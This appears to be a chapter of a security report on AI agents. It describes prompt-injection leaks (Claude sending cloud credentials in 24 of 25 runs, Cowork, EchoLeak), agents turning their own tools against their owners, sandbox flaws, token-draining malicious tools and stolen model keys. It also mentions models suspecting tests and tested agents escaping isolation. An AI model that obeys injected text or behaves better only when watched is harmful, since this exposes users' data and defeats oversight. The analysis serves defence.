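The attacks would have to be rare enough that the model didn't realise it was being tested, because a model that is more careful when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Keeping models from suspecting a test is getting harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released on 9 November 2026, suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

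If the attackers broke none of the 100 assistants, they might still be able to break up to about 3% of such assistants. That result would be a good reason to let an assistant answer strangers when the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing reply. An owner whose assistant can send out passwords or run commands might want a lower figure, which would require testing more assistants. If the attackers broke even five or ten, the people who limit which capabilities agents may combine would have the better case, at least until someone repeated the test on the next model.

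## Whether network and permission limits hold

An owner who expects that a hostile email will eventually fool the model needs limits that still work afterward. A firewall rule or a missing permission restricts the model just as much after it has been tricked as before.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test that shows the advantage of network and permission limits. In February 2026, in a security exercise against the company's own systems, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email asking them to run a ready-made prompt in the coding agent Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was entitled to give Claude instructions, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have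 done the same. Either blocking connections to unknown servers or denying the agent access to the credentials would have stopped the leak.

Limits outside the model can fail too. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing, and had meant to isolate, reached outside systems.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

An allowlist for outbound access checks only where a request is going, not why the agent is sending it or who can read the data on arrival. This matters because many reputable services accept uploads and messages from anyone.

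Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folder its user selects. Its allowlist blocks most of the internet but has to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload its user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account without ever asking for approval. The files in the demonstration included a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers.

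Anthropic describes what seems to be the same leak as a risk it missed. It writes that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data still got out. PromptArmor, however, says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. If so, Anthropic knew about the weakness when it released Cowork.

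The strictest allowlist for the inbox assistant had two entries, the mail server and the model provider. Mail was the obvious route by which data could leave, but the Cowork case shows that data can also leave through the model provider. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose credential a request carries, so that Cowork can reach only the account it is working for. An owner can get similar protection from the relay that holds the model key, if the assistant has no other path to the provider. The relay should discard any key the assistant supplies and refuse everything except model calls.

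Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to every function the destination offers. A short list is therefore harder to judge than it looks, because the owner has to know what each service can do for a stranger.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot's answer then caused the employee's software to send some of the company's data outside the company, without the employee clicking anything.

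*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the failure through several safeguards, including a classifier for hostile instructions and a filter on links. The last safeguard, a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that forwarded the request to it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

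*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that, as far as the discoverers knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the data theft. Ravia's firm sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to make this claim, but Microsoft did have to fix the flaw itself.

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. If an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address, the flaw could expose emails, security codes and private files. The data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was also on the list of permitted sites. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it. Bing was already on the list when Ravia published it in 2025, along with nearly 30 entries in total, several of which covered whole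 families of addresses. Microsoft evidently hadn't checked everything else on the list after closing the first leak. Varonis advises security teams to look for any permitted service that will fetch an address supplied by a user.

ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, took data from a connected Gmail account and sent it out from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have found no trace. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August 2025, about two months after learning of it.

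### Misuse within granted permissions

An agent can leak data without sending it to an unusual destination. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and can query the company's database. A customer files a ticket containing instructions, and after reading it the agent looks up the company's stored login credentials and posts them in a public comment thread. The agent uses only its own account and approved tools, and nothing sets off an alarm.

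Park, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, calls this return-to-tool, meaning that injected text makes the agent use its authorised tools against the people it works for. Theft is only one possible result. In another of his examples, an agent with permission to edit customer records encrypts every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports working attacks of this type in three settings. The third is a system that reads passports to check customers' identities.

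The usual defences don't help much here because they address other threats. To a filter at the edge of the network, the message looks like an ordinary customer complaint. A container isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, but the agent can do the damage without leaving the container. Park argues that database permissions control which tables an agent can open, but not which rows it can read in them.

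PostgreSQL, the database in Park's examples, can also restrict access to individual rows, so he overstates this last point. But someone has to write those rules, and they help only if the database is told which customer the agent is serving at that moment. The owner in the opening scenario also made a more basic mistake by letting an agent that sorts tickets read stored credentials, which it had no reason to do. Withholding that table would have prevented the leak without any new technology. Park calls the scenario "not hypothetical" but names no company where it happened.

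Permissions are harder to narrow for some jobs. Suppose the inbox assistant may reply to twenty known suppliers without approval. One asks what a competitor charged last month, and the assistant quotes the competitor's invoice. The limits allow this because the mail server is on the allowlist, the recipient is approved and the assistant is allowed to read the invoice. A list of approved recipients can't block the reply, but a system such as CaMeL could if someone had recorded who may see each supplier's prices.

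Such a leak is also hard to find afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator would have to compare the reply with what that supplier was supposed to know.

### Flaws in the limits themselves

Software that enforces a limit can have bugs. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (May 2026) described four flaws in OpenClaw that together could let an attacker with a foothold inside its sandbox gain lasting control of the agent.

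| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Write files outside the sandbox, leaving a back door or changing settings | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Obtain API keys and other credentials through commands that had passed a check | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Gain the owner's control over the agent's settings and scheduled jobs | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Read files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |

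OpenClaw's developers have patched all four flaws in fixes dated 23 April 2026. Older copies remain vulnerable, and Cyera tells owners to update and to replace any credential the agent could reach.

The severity scores are debatable, since The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists a second score of 6.3 for both the first and last flaws. An attacker must also get code running inside the sandbox before any of this works, for example through a malicious plugin or a successful injection.

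That requirement makes Cyera's counts of installations on the public internet less relevant than they seem. Cyera cites about 65,000 from one search engine and 180,000 from another. An attacker could reach these flaws through something the agent reads or installs, so owners with a private control page needed the update too. Many of the public installations may already have had it.

A limit can also be weaker than its name suggests. Trend Micro found that a widely used tool for giving agents "read-only" access to PostgreSQL databases could be made to do more than read. The flaw had been public for over a year, yet Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made software packages, still offered the vulnerable version. Park says people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times before Docker Hub removed it, following a report in January 2026. He doesn't know how many of those copies were connected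 to an agent with real data. An owner can avoid relying on the tool's restriction by giving the agent a database account without write permission.

Anthropic's Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code from a folder run before the user had answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads a project's settings.

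### What the limits cost

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, an owner who used to see 50 requests a day would see eight. The stricter limit reduces interruptions because the agent can run most commands without asking when the sandbox confines them to one folder and a list of approved servers.

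Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals were probably correct, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judged prompts any better once they received fewer of them.

Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier approve commands instead of the user. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, or two a day for an agent that runs 500. It also misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what its user asked. The classifier rarely interrupts harmless work, but it is another model making a judgement, and Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox.

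Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its sandbox prevents, so there is no figure to compare with the AgentDojo results for permission checks. Set-up effort varies by user. A Cowork user gets the virtual machine and allowlist ready-made, while the owner of the inbox assistant has to build the proxy and the relay, then keep both working whenever a supplier changes its address.

Owners may underestimate what they give up when they later make exceptions to these limits. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. It later moved locally installed MCP servers out too, because they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine changed and sometimes needed other programs on the computer. Anthropic says the first change made little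 difference to security, since the limits still apply to any code the agent runs. After the second, those servers run on the user's computer like any other installed program, and companies have to decide which ones to allow.

Anthropic had good reasons for both changes, and an owner will usually have a good reason for each new entry on an allowlist. When Claude Code needs a new site, it prompts the user for permission, and a user in the habit of approving will probably say yes. After a year, the list may permit far more than its owner would have accepted at the start.

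People can also overestimate what a partial limit covers. Claude Code's sandbox restricts commands, but the agent's built-in file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the computer. Anthropic says so in its documentation and warns that any setup with outbound network access can leak whatever the agent can read. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic had claimed more confidently that sandboxing left a successful injection "fully isolated". The Cowork leak three months later involved a different product but the same kind of limit.

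Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Many companies run security software that monitors each computer for signs of intrusion, but it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits isn't the same as live monitoring. A company then has to choose between confining the agent more tightly and watching what it does live.

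### Design, configuration and software flaws

The cases differ in whether the limit did what its makers intended.

| Limit | What went wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork's allowlist | A permitted service accepted files for a stranger's account | Design |
| Copilot's list of permitted sites | Permitted Microsoft services passed data to outsiders | Design, combined with software flaws in other safeguards |
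| The ticket agent's database permissions | The agent could read credentials it didn't need | Configuration |
| Limits on the phished employee's agent | The agent could read cloud credentials and contact an unknown server | Configuration |
| OpenClaw control pages without a login | Strangers could command the agent | Configuration, made easier by early versions |
| The "read-only" database tool | It could do more than read | Software flaw |
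| OpenClaw's sandbox and ownership check | The four Claw Chain flaws | Software flaw |
| Claude Code's trust question | Code ran before the user answered | Software flaw |

An owner can fix a configuration mistake alone and can usually fix a software flaw by installing an update, but neither step fixes a design failure. Even if Cowork's user had installed every update and had every setting correct, the files would have been at risk until Anthropic changed what the proxy checked. The assistant that quotes one supplier's prices to another has the same kind of problem, because its owner can't specify what they want through the settings on a recipient list.

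These cases can't show which type is most common. Security firms publish the flaws they find, and a company that gave its agent too much access has little reason to announce it.

Established components may deserve more trust than new ones because they have survived many more years of attack. Anthropic says that the established parts of its products, such as the virtual machine software, held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. That is one company's experience, but the Claw Chain flaws fit the pattern because they were in OpenClaw's own new code.

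### Evidence that a limit is adequate

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, so he is unsure how far to trust those products. He praises Anthropic's account for describing its techniques in detail. An owner needs to know at least which of the agent's tools a limit covers and what it checks about each request, and the phrase "runs in a sandbox" doesn't specify either.

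A useful test of these limits would assume that the model has already followed the attacker's instructions. Testers would take the agent's place, with its tools and credentials, and try to get planted data out. If they relied on hostile emails instead, the model might refuse every instruction and the limits would never be tested. Anthropic's phishing exercise came close to such a test, because Claude obeyed in nearly all of the 25 runs. Anthropic says that network and file limits would have stopped the leak, but it doesn't report repeating the runs with those limits in place.

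Repeating a test matters less for network and permission limits than for a model. A firewall rule that refuses a request once will normally refuse it every time, so testers learn more by trying each function of every permitted service. Flaws that depend on timing, including two of the Claw Chain flaws and part of SearchLeak, are an exception, because a single failed attempt proves little about them.

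The testers should also look for leaks that can happen even when every call is allowed. For the ticket agent, they could plant a made-up record for one customer and check whether it appears in another customer's thread. For the inbox assistant, they could plant a false price in one supplier's invoice and check whether it appears in replies to other suppliers. They can run both tests without knowing how an attacker would word the request.

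An owner would want to know how many ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same settings, since people will soon add exceptions to a limit that blocks too much. Each exception or update needs another test, because even a good result applies only to the version and the list that the testers used.

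## How large a bill outsiders and faults can cause

An agent that stays inside its sandbox and leaks no secrets can still run up a bill, because even the strictest allowlist has to let it reach the model provider. The bill depends on how many calls the agent makes and how much text the host sends with each one, both of which outsiders and ordinary faults can influence.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

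Suppose a job starts with a context of P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the host keeps every result. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. Zhang and colleagues add these up in *Persistent Billable State* and get a total input, over N calls, of

N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T

The first term grows in step with the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the provider charges for each result again in every later call. With P = 5,000, T = 2,000 and a price of $4 per million input tokens, the formula gives these figures:

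| Calls | Input in the last call | Total input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 tokens | 140,000 tokens | $0.56 |
| 50 | 103,000 tokens | 2.7 million tokens | $10.80 |
| 100 | 203,000 tokens | 10.4 million tokens | $41.60 |

Making five times as many calls costs about 19 times as much. In the 50-call job, the tools supply 98,000 tokens, but the owner pays for each of them 25 times on average. The formula leaves out the model's output, which costs more per token and is also added to the context.

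The growth eventually slows because every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in one call. Once the window is full, the host has to stop, drop old material or summarise it, and after that the bill rises only in proportion to the number of calls. But at $4 per million tokens, a call with 200,000 tokens of context still costs $0.80, so an agent that made one such call every minute would spend about $1,150 a day.

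### Current prices and caching

The $4 is a round number, and actual prices vary widely. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a malicious add-on for OpenClaw and calculated the cost of each run from July 2026 list prices. Their totals imply the input prices for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek below. The Mistral price is the one Zhang and colleagues used in August.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | 10 calls | 50 calls |
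|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $0.42 | $8.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $0.18 | $3.38 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | $0.02 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.02 | $0.38 |

The same 50-call job therefore costs about 20 times as much on the most expensive of these models as on the cheapest. An owner who picks a strong model because it better resists hostile messages also pays more for every token a stranger makes it read.

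Caching can lower these costs considerably. A provider can store the result of processing the beginning of a context and charge less if the host soon sends the same beginning again. For cached tokens, Mistral charges a tenth of its normal input price on Mistral Small 4, and Groq, which runs other developers' models, charges half on the model Zhang and colleagues tested.

If the cache worked on every call of the 50-call job, the owner would pay full price for each token once and the lower price after that. At $4 per million tokens, the job would cost $5.61 with Groq's discount and $1.45 with Mistral's, instead of $10.80. The cost would still grow faster than the number of calls. With Mistral's discount, 100 calls would cost $4.89, more than three times as much as 50.

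The cache doesn't always work, either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Mistral served 58% of the input from its cache, which halved the cost, but Groq served only 2%, which saved less than 1%. Caches also expire when unused for a while, so an agent that runs once an hour may pay full price each time.

### Routine checks and incoming mail

An always-on agent costs money even when nothing happens. OpenClaw can wake itself on a schedule, and each time the host sends the model its standing instructions, the owner's workspace files and descriptions of the tools. It also sends the instructions for every add-on skill the owner has enabled, whether or not the job needs them.

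Even small jobs can be expensive. An ordinary request to Dong and Lu's OpenClaw installation used about 61,000 input tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and produced a 343-token answer. It cost 19 cents without any caching discount. If an hourly check cost the same, the owner would pay about $135 a month for the checks alone, or under $6 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are probably overestimates, because a check that finds no new mail should need fewer calls than a full request. Dong and Lu name scheduled runs as a risk, but they switched them off during their tests to avoid an unexpected bill.

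Incoming mail adds to the bill, and strangers control how much arrives. In the HackMyClaw challenge, Fiu's owner paid five to fifteen cents per email. At that rate, a thousand junk emails a day would cost $50 to $150 a day, while the sender would pay almost nothing. Filtering spam before the agent reads it would stop much of this, though varied messages from many addresses might still get through.

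One long message can cost as much as many short ones. Suppose a stranger sends the inbox assistant an email with a 50,000-token attachment, and the host keeps the whole attachment in the context for the ten calls needed to write a reply. The owner then pays for 500,000 tokens, or $2 at $4 per million without caching. The owner would pay this even if the model resisted prompt injection perfectly.

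An attack doesn't raise the bill for owners with a flat monthly subscription, but it can interrupt their service. In *Token Torching*, a blog post for the security firm Bitsight, Stevens points out that an attacker can deny victims the service by using up their usage limit. The assistant then stops working until the limit resets.

### Tools that prolong the work

A page or tool can also make the agent take more steps than the job needs. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* lists this as a known attack technique and describes two forms. In one, hostile text makes the agent run needless searches or tool calls, such as looking up online what it could have read from a local file. In the other, the agent keeps giving itself new tasks.

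*Persistent Billable State*, from September 2026, has the most detailed measurements. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models, with a malicious tool in most of them and an honest one in the rest. The malicious tool padded its results and suggested another call, in six variations, two of which weren't available for every family. A further 13 sessions brought the total to 256. Only 78 of these used a model with a list price above zero, so the dollar figures come from those:

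| What the tool did | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hostile | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Returned padding and a reason to continue | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 |
| Also varied the padding's format and length | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 |
| Spread the work over several tools | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 |
| Started small and grew later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 |
| Asked the model for long answers | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 |
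| Adjusted its results to avoid notice | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 |

The median attack session cost 72 cents, about 50 times as much as the median ordinary session. Attackers who tried to stay hidden generally did less damage. The median was eight cents when the tool adjusted its results to stay below a suspected limit. The exact ratios aren't very reliable, because there were only nine ordinary sessions and as few as three sessions for some attacks.

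Most of the extra cost came from extra steps. In a separate comparison on two other models, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of calls equal in attacked and ordinary sessions, and the attacked sessions cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. A padded result isn't very expensive by itself, but it becomes expensive when it leads the agent to continue.

Some models continued much more readily than others. Llama 3.3 stopped within two turns in all nine of its sessions with the simplest attack, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large often continued long enough for costs to build up. Repeated runs of the same attack on the same model could also end very differently, so an owner can't count on the model to stop in time.

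In the paper's most striking result, the total input of one session on Mistral Large was 14,293 times the input of its first call. This ratio doesn't show how much the attack raised the owner's bill, because it compares the session with its own first call rather than with an ordinary session.

The sessions also started from a trigger of only two to ten tokens, and a very small first call inflates the ratio of total tokens to first-call tokens. In the ten-call example above, the total of 140,000 tokens is 28 times the first call's 5,000. If the same job started with 10 tokens, the total would fall to 90,100, but the ratio would rise more than 300-fold, to 9,010.

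Even harmless sessions score highly on this measure. In five of the six model families, the median ordinary session's total input was 24 to 55 times the input of its first call. On Mistral Large, the median was 24 for ordinary sessions and 4,337 for the simplest attack, about 180 times as high. That ratio is a fairer guide to what the attack added on that model.

The models were also old by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Llama 3.3 came out that December. A newer model might detect that it was making no progress and stop, but newer models can also work through much longer jobs, which would give a malicious tool more time. The highest cost in these tests was $3.40, and a current model could exceed it.

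To run up a large bill, an attacker would need many sessions or very long ones. Zhang and colleagues ran two short attack sessions at a time on gpt-oss-120b, a cheap model, and spent about 12 cents a minute. At that rate, $10 would last 86 minutes. When they spaced the sessions out and included the provider's delays and retries, $10 would have lasted about 16 hours. The tool can also act only when the agent calls it, whereas a stranger can send another email at any time.

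### What the other ratios measure

*Beyond Max Tokens*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports a 658-fold increase in output tokens, the text that the model writes. The malicious tool in the study returned its answer only after the agent had called it several times and written out a long sequence on each call. On Mistral Large, the average query used 57,255 output tokens with this tool and 87 with the benign version.

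The ratio is large partly because the starting figure is small, as with Zhang and colleagues' ratio. Llama 3.3 wrote more tokens under attack (81,830), but its ratio was only 315 because it normally wrote 260. The lowest ratio in the tests was about 66. At Sonnet 4.6's output price of $15 per million tokens, 57,255 tokens would cost 86 cents.

These tests ran in a simulator that imitates an agent's loop, and the agents nearly always completed the task. In one set of tests, Llama 3.3 succeeded on 96.2% of queries with the malicious tool, compared with 98.1% normally. Zhou and colleagues also measured a 100- to 560-fold rise in energy use. An owner who runs a model on their own hardware would avoid the provider's bill but still pay for the extra electricity and have a slower machine.

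*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses MCP tools that send the agent into a loop. Zhang and colleagues cite its highest result as 142 times the usual number of tokens.

*Clawdrain* comes closest to an owner's situation because Dong and Lu used a working copy of OpenClaw. They installed a skill that claimed to verify the freshness of news data. The skill released the headlines only after the agent had passed several stages and supplied a long list of numbers at each one. An earlier version of the paper reported six to seven times the normal number of tokens. The current version tests three models with lists of different lengths and reports total input between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of an ordinary request.

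| Model | Ordinary request | Most demanding version of the skill | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 16.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.12 |

Gemini had by far the highest ratio, but Claude's run cost more than three times as much in dollars. Claude also failed to return the headlines, so its owner would have paid a dollar for nothing. Dong and Lu counted cached tokens at full price, so all these costs are upper limits. About 95% of Claude's input came from the cache. With a 90% discount on those tokens, its run would have cost about 21 cents and an ordinary request about five cents, so the attack would still have multiplied the bill by more than four.

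For an agent with a shell, input seems to be a bigger problem than output. In Dong and Lu's tests, the agents avoided writing much of the output by using short scripts to generate the numbers, but input still accumulated and made up $0.93 of Claude's $1.01 bill. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, treat output as the main cost and growing input as a secondary effect.

| Study | Highest ratio | What it compares | Setting |
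|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | A session's total input with the input of its own first call | Paid and free model services |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens with a malicious tool and with the honest one | Simulator |
| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | 142 | Tokens used with and without tools that form a loop | Agents with MCP tools |
| Dong and Lu | 16.40 | Total input with a malicious skill and for an ordinary request | Working OpenClaw installation |

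These ratios can't be used to rank the attacks because each is measured from a different baseline. The cost per job and the number of jobs a day are more useful to an owner. If the inbox assistant used the mildest version of the Clawdrain skill 20 times a day on Sonnet 4.6, the skill would add about $12 a day at full price, or about $370 a month.

An owner watching the agent might notice the attack, because the chat window would show repeated tool calls and the answer would take longer, by nearly a minute for Gemini in one run. But a terminal that shows only short progress messages would hide most of this, and the owner of a scheduled job may notice nothing until they check the logs or the bill.

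### Loops without an attacker

Faults can produce the same pattern without any hostile text. Suppose the inbox assistant can't save a file and retries once a minute for eight hours, getting a 200-token error message each time. The host resends all the earlier error messages with each attempt, so with a starting context of 5,000 tokens, the 480 calls would use about 25 million input tokens and cost $102 at $4 per million. A cache that worked every time and gave a 90% discount would reduce this to about $11.

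A loop can be cheap if it runs slowly and carries little history. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents kept answering each other for nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens.

Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns in *Token Budgets* includes larger losses, and one of about $2,150 dominates its monetary total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code. The agent repeatedly summarised its history to free up space, so a feature meant to shorten the context increased the bill. Anthropic fixed the reported fault within two days, but a later report of a similar fault cited at least ten other reports, filed between August and December 2025.

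A third case involved Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, in which a second model, the observer, takes notes on the agent's work. During jobs with many tool calls, the observer could receive up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $4 per million tokens, that call would cost $8, and an owner who counted only the main agent's calls would miss it.

Khan's wider collection of 110 entries includes feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged, as well as the 63 confirmed overruns. Retry loops form the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by problems with seeing what an agent costs, with 22. The group sizes are approximate because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

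The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan found its cases by searching issue trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". People rarely file a report when an agent stays within its budget, and closed products such as Cursor don't appear at all. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many jobs ran without trouble, which the trackers don't record.

Khan partly addressed this by examining 20 other projects, chosen by popularity without regard to cost complaints. Twelve had at least one relevant report. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few badly written programs, but a project with thousands of users counts as affected even if only one of them reported an overrun. Khan also found no case in which a developer had prevented the overrun before anyone paid. This is weak evidence that developers fail to catch such faults, because a fault caught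 before release seldom produces a complaint.

### Traps for crawlers and agents

Some website owners deliberately waste automated visitors' resources. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a free tarpit, which is a program that keeps automated visitors busy without giving them anything useful. Its pages load slowly and contain random links to more such pages, so a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) can follow the links forever.

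The program's pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, reports millions of visits from crawlers. Someone who claimed to run an AI company replied that such traps are easy to avoid. The visits show that crawlers enter the maze, but not how much the companies behind them lost.

The operator of a crawler that collects training data pays mostly for bandwidth, storage and computing time. An agent that reads each page with a model also uses tokens, and because its history stays in the context, each further page costs more than the last. But an agent looking for a train time might give up after a few pages of nonsense, so even data from millions of crawler visits can't establish how long an agent would stay.

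Stevens calls deliberately wasting an AI system's tokens "token torching". The post describes contradictions or puzzles hidden in a web page or PDF, which the model tries to resolve while working on something else. Stevens calls these methods very effective but names no victim and gives no measured loss. Bitsight sells products that it says can help.

Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack, *OverThink*, that placed decoy problems in material a model retrieved. The model used more tokens for reasoning but still gave the right answer.

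*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the *OverThink* researchers, turns the same idea into a defence for websites. It proposes that a site make an agent solve a puzzle before it gets access. The puzzle has to take little work for the site to set and a lot for the agent to solve. Ordinary coding and maths problems didn't meet these requirements, so the researchers designed their own puzzles and tried them with real web agents on a website and MCP servers that they had set up.

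Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) suggest using decoys against AI agents that break into computer networks. While an intruder uses time and computing power on a fake server, it can't use them to attack a real one. They cite a study in which 130 professional security testers sent 52% of their commands to decoys, though the study tested people rather than AI agents. They also point to AI Labyrinth, a trap the web company Cloudflare made for misbehaving bots.

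Ophidian Hydrocarbon Technologies' *Adversarial Agentic Commerce Engine for the Token Economy* is a satire, and the company's name is a play on "snake oil". It presents ClawGuard as a way to make money from visiting agents by hijacking them and selling their tokens. The page claims that this costs the site between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of what a traditional defence would. Those figures should not be taken as measurements, but sending a page of text does cost far less than having a large model read it.

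| Cause of wasted resources | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops and similar faults | Happens in ordinary use | Khan's 63 reports |
| Large numbers of emails to an agent | Happened in a public challenge | HackMyClaw's bill of more than $500 |
| Tarpits for crawlers | Deployed | Millions of visits, by the creator's count |
| Malicious tools and skills | Demonstrated by researchers | Up to $3.40 a session |
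| Puzzles hidden in retrieved text | Demonstrated by researchers | *OverThink* |
| Puzzles that an agent must solve to enter a site | Demonstrated by researchers | Kumar and colleagues' tests on their own site and servers |
| Decoys that waste a hostile agent's computing power | Proposed | Results with human attackers |
| A market in visiting agents' tokens | Satire | None |

The largest loss documented in these sources came from a fault. None of the sources describes a criminal running up a large bill through someone else's agent. Such attacks may be rare because they earn the attacker nothing directly, or victims may mistake them for ordinary heavy use.

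### The site owner's argument

People who set these traps argue that politer methods have failed. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages bots should avoid, but bots don't have to obey it. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the large AI companies' crawlers generally follow it, while web agents often don't. The site's owner can also block visitors by the name they give or by their network address, but a bot can change either.

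The site owner pays for a crawler's visits. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. One argument for traps is that the crawler's operator has been spending the owner's money without permission, and a trap makes the operator bear some of the cost.

A cost per page also affects heavy users most. If a puzzle took 5,000 output tokens to solve, at $15 per million tokens, one page would cost an agent's operator 7.5 cents. A million pages, with a puzzle for each, would cost $75,000. Most individual visitors would hardly notice the price, but it could make bulk copying uneconomic.

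The argument is weaker when the visitor is someone's personal AI assistant. A tarpit for training crawlers costs an AI company money, but a trap for agents may cost a private person money when they only wanted a train time and could have become the site's customer. That person probably doesn't know which sites the agent visits or what their robots.txt files say. A site often can't tell crawlers from personal agents, especially if the agent uses an ordinary browser.

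Whether the visitor can refuse also matters. Kumar and colleagues' puzzle comes before access, so a well-designed agent could decide that the page isn't worth the work and leave. Hidden text that sets the agent extra work gives it no such choice, and for the person paying, it is the same as an attack. A site owner can best justify a trap on pages that robots.txt tells automated visitors to avoid, because an agent that follows the rules would never enter it.

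## Stolen model keys and the resale of access

A malicious tool can waste an owner's money only while the agent is using it, and the agent usually waits for one model call to finish before it starts the next. But someone who has copied the model API key can send many requests at once, straight to the provider from their own machines, and pick the most expensive models the account allows. The owner's sandbox, allowlist and approval prompts restrict only the agent, so they don't affect these requests.

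Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a case from Google's threat researchers in which a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The thief averaged at least 17 calls a second, at roughly $2 each. An agent making one such call a minute would have spent less than $1,000 in the same time.

### How a resale trade grew

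People were stealing model keys before a trade in stolen access developed. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* describes someone who collected OpenAI keys from public code on Replit, a collaborative coding site. The person claimed to have found more than 1,000 working keys and gave strangers free use of an account with a $150,000 limit.

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the security firm Sysdig, gave the practice its best-known name. It describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a server running vulnerable software and tried them on ten hosted model services. Sysdig concluded that they meant to sell the access. Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported a tenfold rise in requests in July 2024. Most were for role-play, according to CyberInsider, and many came from countries such as Russia, where the big AI companies restrict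 access.

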